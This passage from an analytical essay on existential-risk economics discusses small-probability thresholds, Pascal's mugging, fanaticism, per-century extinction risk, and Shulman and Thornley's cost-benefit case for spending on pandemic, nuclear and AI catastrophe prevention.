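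The size of the budget depends on the limit placed on the value of the future. If the whole future can be worth at most 100 times as much as the eight billion people now alive, Bostrom's 10^−8 reduction in risk is worth at most 8,000 lives instead of 100 million. If the limit is 10,000 times, the reduction is worth at most 800,000 lives. No observation can show which limit is right, just as none could settle the level of Weitzman's lower bound on consumption.

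Ignoring small probabilities has a more basic flaw, which is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. An even chance of ten more happy years is well above any plausible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas consider ignoring only the best or worst outcomes whose combined probability is below the threshold. This has the strange implication that a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

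A threshold would defeat the mugger's argument but not Bostrom's. A 1 percent risk of extinction is far too high to ignore, so a project that lowers it to 0.999999 percent counts in full, as long as a very long future is itself likely enough to pass the threshold. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* reports a similar argument, that discounting small probabilities protects against muggers without dismissing the far future. A planner could instead apply the threshold to the *change* in risk, but would then ignore every one of the 100,000 grants in the earlier example and lose their combined reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

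### Following the multiplication

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson argues that a tiny chance of an arbitrarily large good can be better than a guaranteed modest one. Harris's summary of the paper gives the example of a donor with £1,500 to give away. Spending it on malaria nets would very likely save a life. Another charity hopes to simulate brains in computers so that worthwhile lives can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. Wilkinson would choose the second charity if its expected value were higher.

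Wilkinson defends fanaticism by pointing to the implications of rejecting it. Someone who rejects it must turn down attractive trades, and must also either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or rank similar gambles inconsistently. If the value of an extra life depends on how much good the world has already contained, a donor might also have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing a charity. In some cases, the donor would choose one option while knowing that learning more about the past would lead them to prefer the other, whatever they learned. Wilkinson finds all this harder to believe than fanaticism. His *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian argument against later objections.

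Beckstead and Thomas also describe problems with recklessness. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with a probability of a half, 4 with a probability of a quarter, 8 with a probability of an eighth, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person would prefer it to any prize it could pay. After playing once, they would always swap their winnings for another gamble, even though the two gambles are identical.

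A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. This is awkward for anyone who supports work on preventing extinction purely because the product of probability and value is large. If there is any chance that some religious practice brings eternal happiness, the same calculation favors that practice over saving 10^16 lives, and so over the work on extinction.

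Philosophers have not agreed on how to resolve Pascal's mugging. Their examples specify the probability of the payoff, which a planner can rarely do. Wilkinson gives good reasons to act on a known probability of 10^−20 when the payoff is large enough. He does not explain how to tell whether a project has such a probability, or whether its chance of success exceeds its chance of doing equal harm.

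### Risks in later centuries

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that estimates such as Bostrom's are inflated. One of his objections is that surviving this century does not secure the next billion years, because humanity must also survive every later century.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each century humanity survives brings v lives and that the risk of extinction in every century is r. If humanity survives this century, the expected number of lives is v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + …, which equals v/r. At a risk of 20 percent, that is only five centuries' worth of lives. The table shows the value of lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point, using Bostrom's figure of a billion lives a century and his billion-year limit.

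| Risk in each later century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Lives gained by the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 billion | 50 |
| 1% | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 trillion | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.3 × 10^15 | 63 million |
| zero | 10^16 | 100 million |

The same cut would save an average of 80 of the eight billion people alive now. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, present people count for more in the calculation than all future people. The result gets close to Bostrom's figure only if the risk falls to about one in ten million a century and stays there.

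The model also implies that the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on the size of the risk, a surprising result for people who think the danger is great. Removing a fraction f lowers the risk by f × r, and each unit of reduction is worth v/r, so the gain is f × v. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half as much as a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 percent a century or 0.2 percent.

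Defenders of Bostrom's argument can answer that the risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which it learns to control its technologies or spreads to other planets. If so, surviving this century would secure a very long future. Even a small chance of this restores much of the original value. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk later falls to zero, the cut is worth about a million lives, almost all of them from that 1 percent chance. The answer is valid, but it relies on another probability that nobody can estimate, and the value of the cut is again proportional to it.

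A different answer is that some work lowers the risk permanently. In the model, lowering the risk from 20 to 10 percent for only this century adds half a century to humanity's expected future. Lowering it from 20 to 10 percent in every century adds five centuries, extending the expected future from four centuries to nine. A lasting treaty or safety method would therefore be worth ten times as much as one that had to be replaced after a century. It would still be worth far less than 10^16 lives unless the remaining risk fell almost to zero.

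### The case that needs only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not use the argument from future people at all. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices by the living for minute reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. Paying for these would mean raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks, which voters would not tolerate for long.

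How far the argument overshoots depends on how spending reduces risk. Counting 10^16 future lives instead of eight billion present ones multiplies the stake by about 1.25 million. If each $10 billion halves the remaining risk, the larger stake justifies only 20 more halvings, or about $200 billion in extra spending. If risk instead follows the power curve from the cybersecurity model, with β = 1, the best budget grows roughly with the square root of the stake, so a budget of $100 billion would become about $110 trillion, close to the world's annual output.

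Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as they already do for road safety. Like Jones, they base their case mainly on the lives of people now alive, but they estimate the cost of a list of measures, whereas he assumes a curve relating spending to risk. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Drawing on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI, 5 percent from nuclear war and 3 percent from engineered pandemics. The combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if it is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

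Their measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The largest items are the biodefence programme in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, at about $176 billion, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, at about $122 billion. Nuclear diplomacy gets $10 billion, and so does AI safety and governance.

They assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is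 about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

### Testing the assumed reduction

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this a low bar. By their figures, a catastrophe would strike 18 or 19 of these worlds, so the package would have to prevent about one in 19 of those catastrophes. To break even at $400 billion, it would have to prevent one in 30. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it would have to prevent one in three to break even, which is much harder to believe.

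The measures also differ greatly, which the total does not show. The table gives the break-even risk reduction for each, using the cautious values that produced the $646 billion.

| Danger | Cost of the measures | Risk over the decade | Cut needed to break even (percentage points) | Share of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | $300bn | 0.30% | 0.046 | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10bn | 0.51% | 0.0015 | 0.3% |
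| AI | $10bn | 1.05% | 0.0015 | 0.15% |

About 94 percent of the itemised money goes to pandemics, the danger with the smallest risk in the table. To break even, the pandemic measures would have to remove about 15 percent of the risk of a pandemic that kills five billion people. The AI measures would have to remove only a 700th of the AI risk, or 1.5 percent if that risk were ten times lower. A government that could afford only part of the package should therefore probably start with AI and nuclear war, provided that the money would really reduce those risks. Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures.

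A better defence of the pandemic measures needs no estimate of unprecedented disasters. Shulman and Thornley cite a figure of $16 trillion for COVID-19's cost to the United States. If such a pandemic occurs about once a century, lowering its yearly probability from 1 to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. It is uncertain whether wastewater monitoring and prototype vaccines can prevent one COVID-sized pandemic in five, but existing evidence bears much more directly on that question than on the one about five billion deaths. The table's risk estimate is also too low for this purpose, because Ord's 3 percent covers only pandemics from which humanity would never recover.

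Shulman and Thornley also claim that their policy would lower existential risk by almost as much as a policy that counted every future life. They expect returns to fall steeply, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and leave less risk for later ones to remove. However, their best guess is that the package would lower a 1.85 percent risk by 0.5 percentage points, leaving almost three quarters of it. Their claim holds only if the remaining risk is very hard to remove at any price, which nobody has measured.

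The main thing their policy would leave out is refuges, where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Refuges do little for most people alive today, so they fail a test based on present lives. Shulman and Thornley would fund them from what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. They think an average of $5 a year per American, or $1.65 billion a year in total, would be enough for extensive refuges. Support may grow when people think about the long term. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences.
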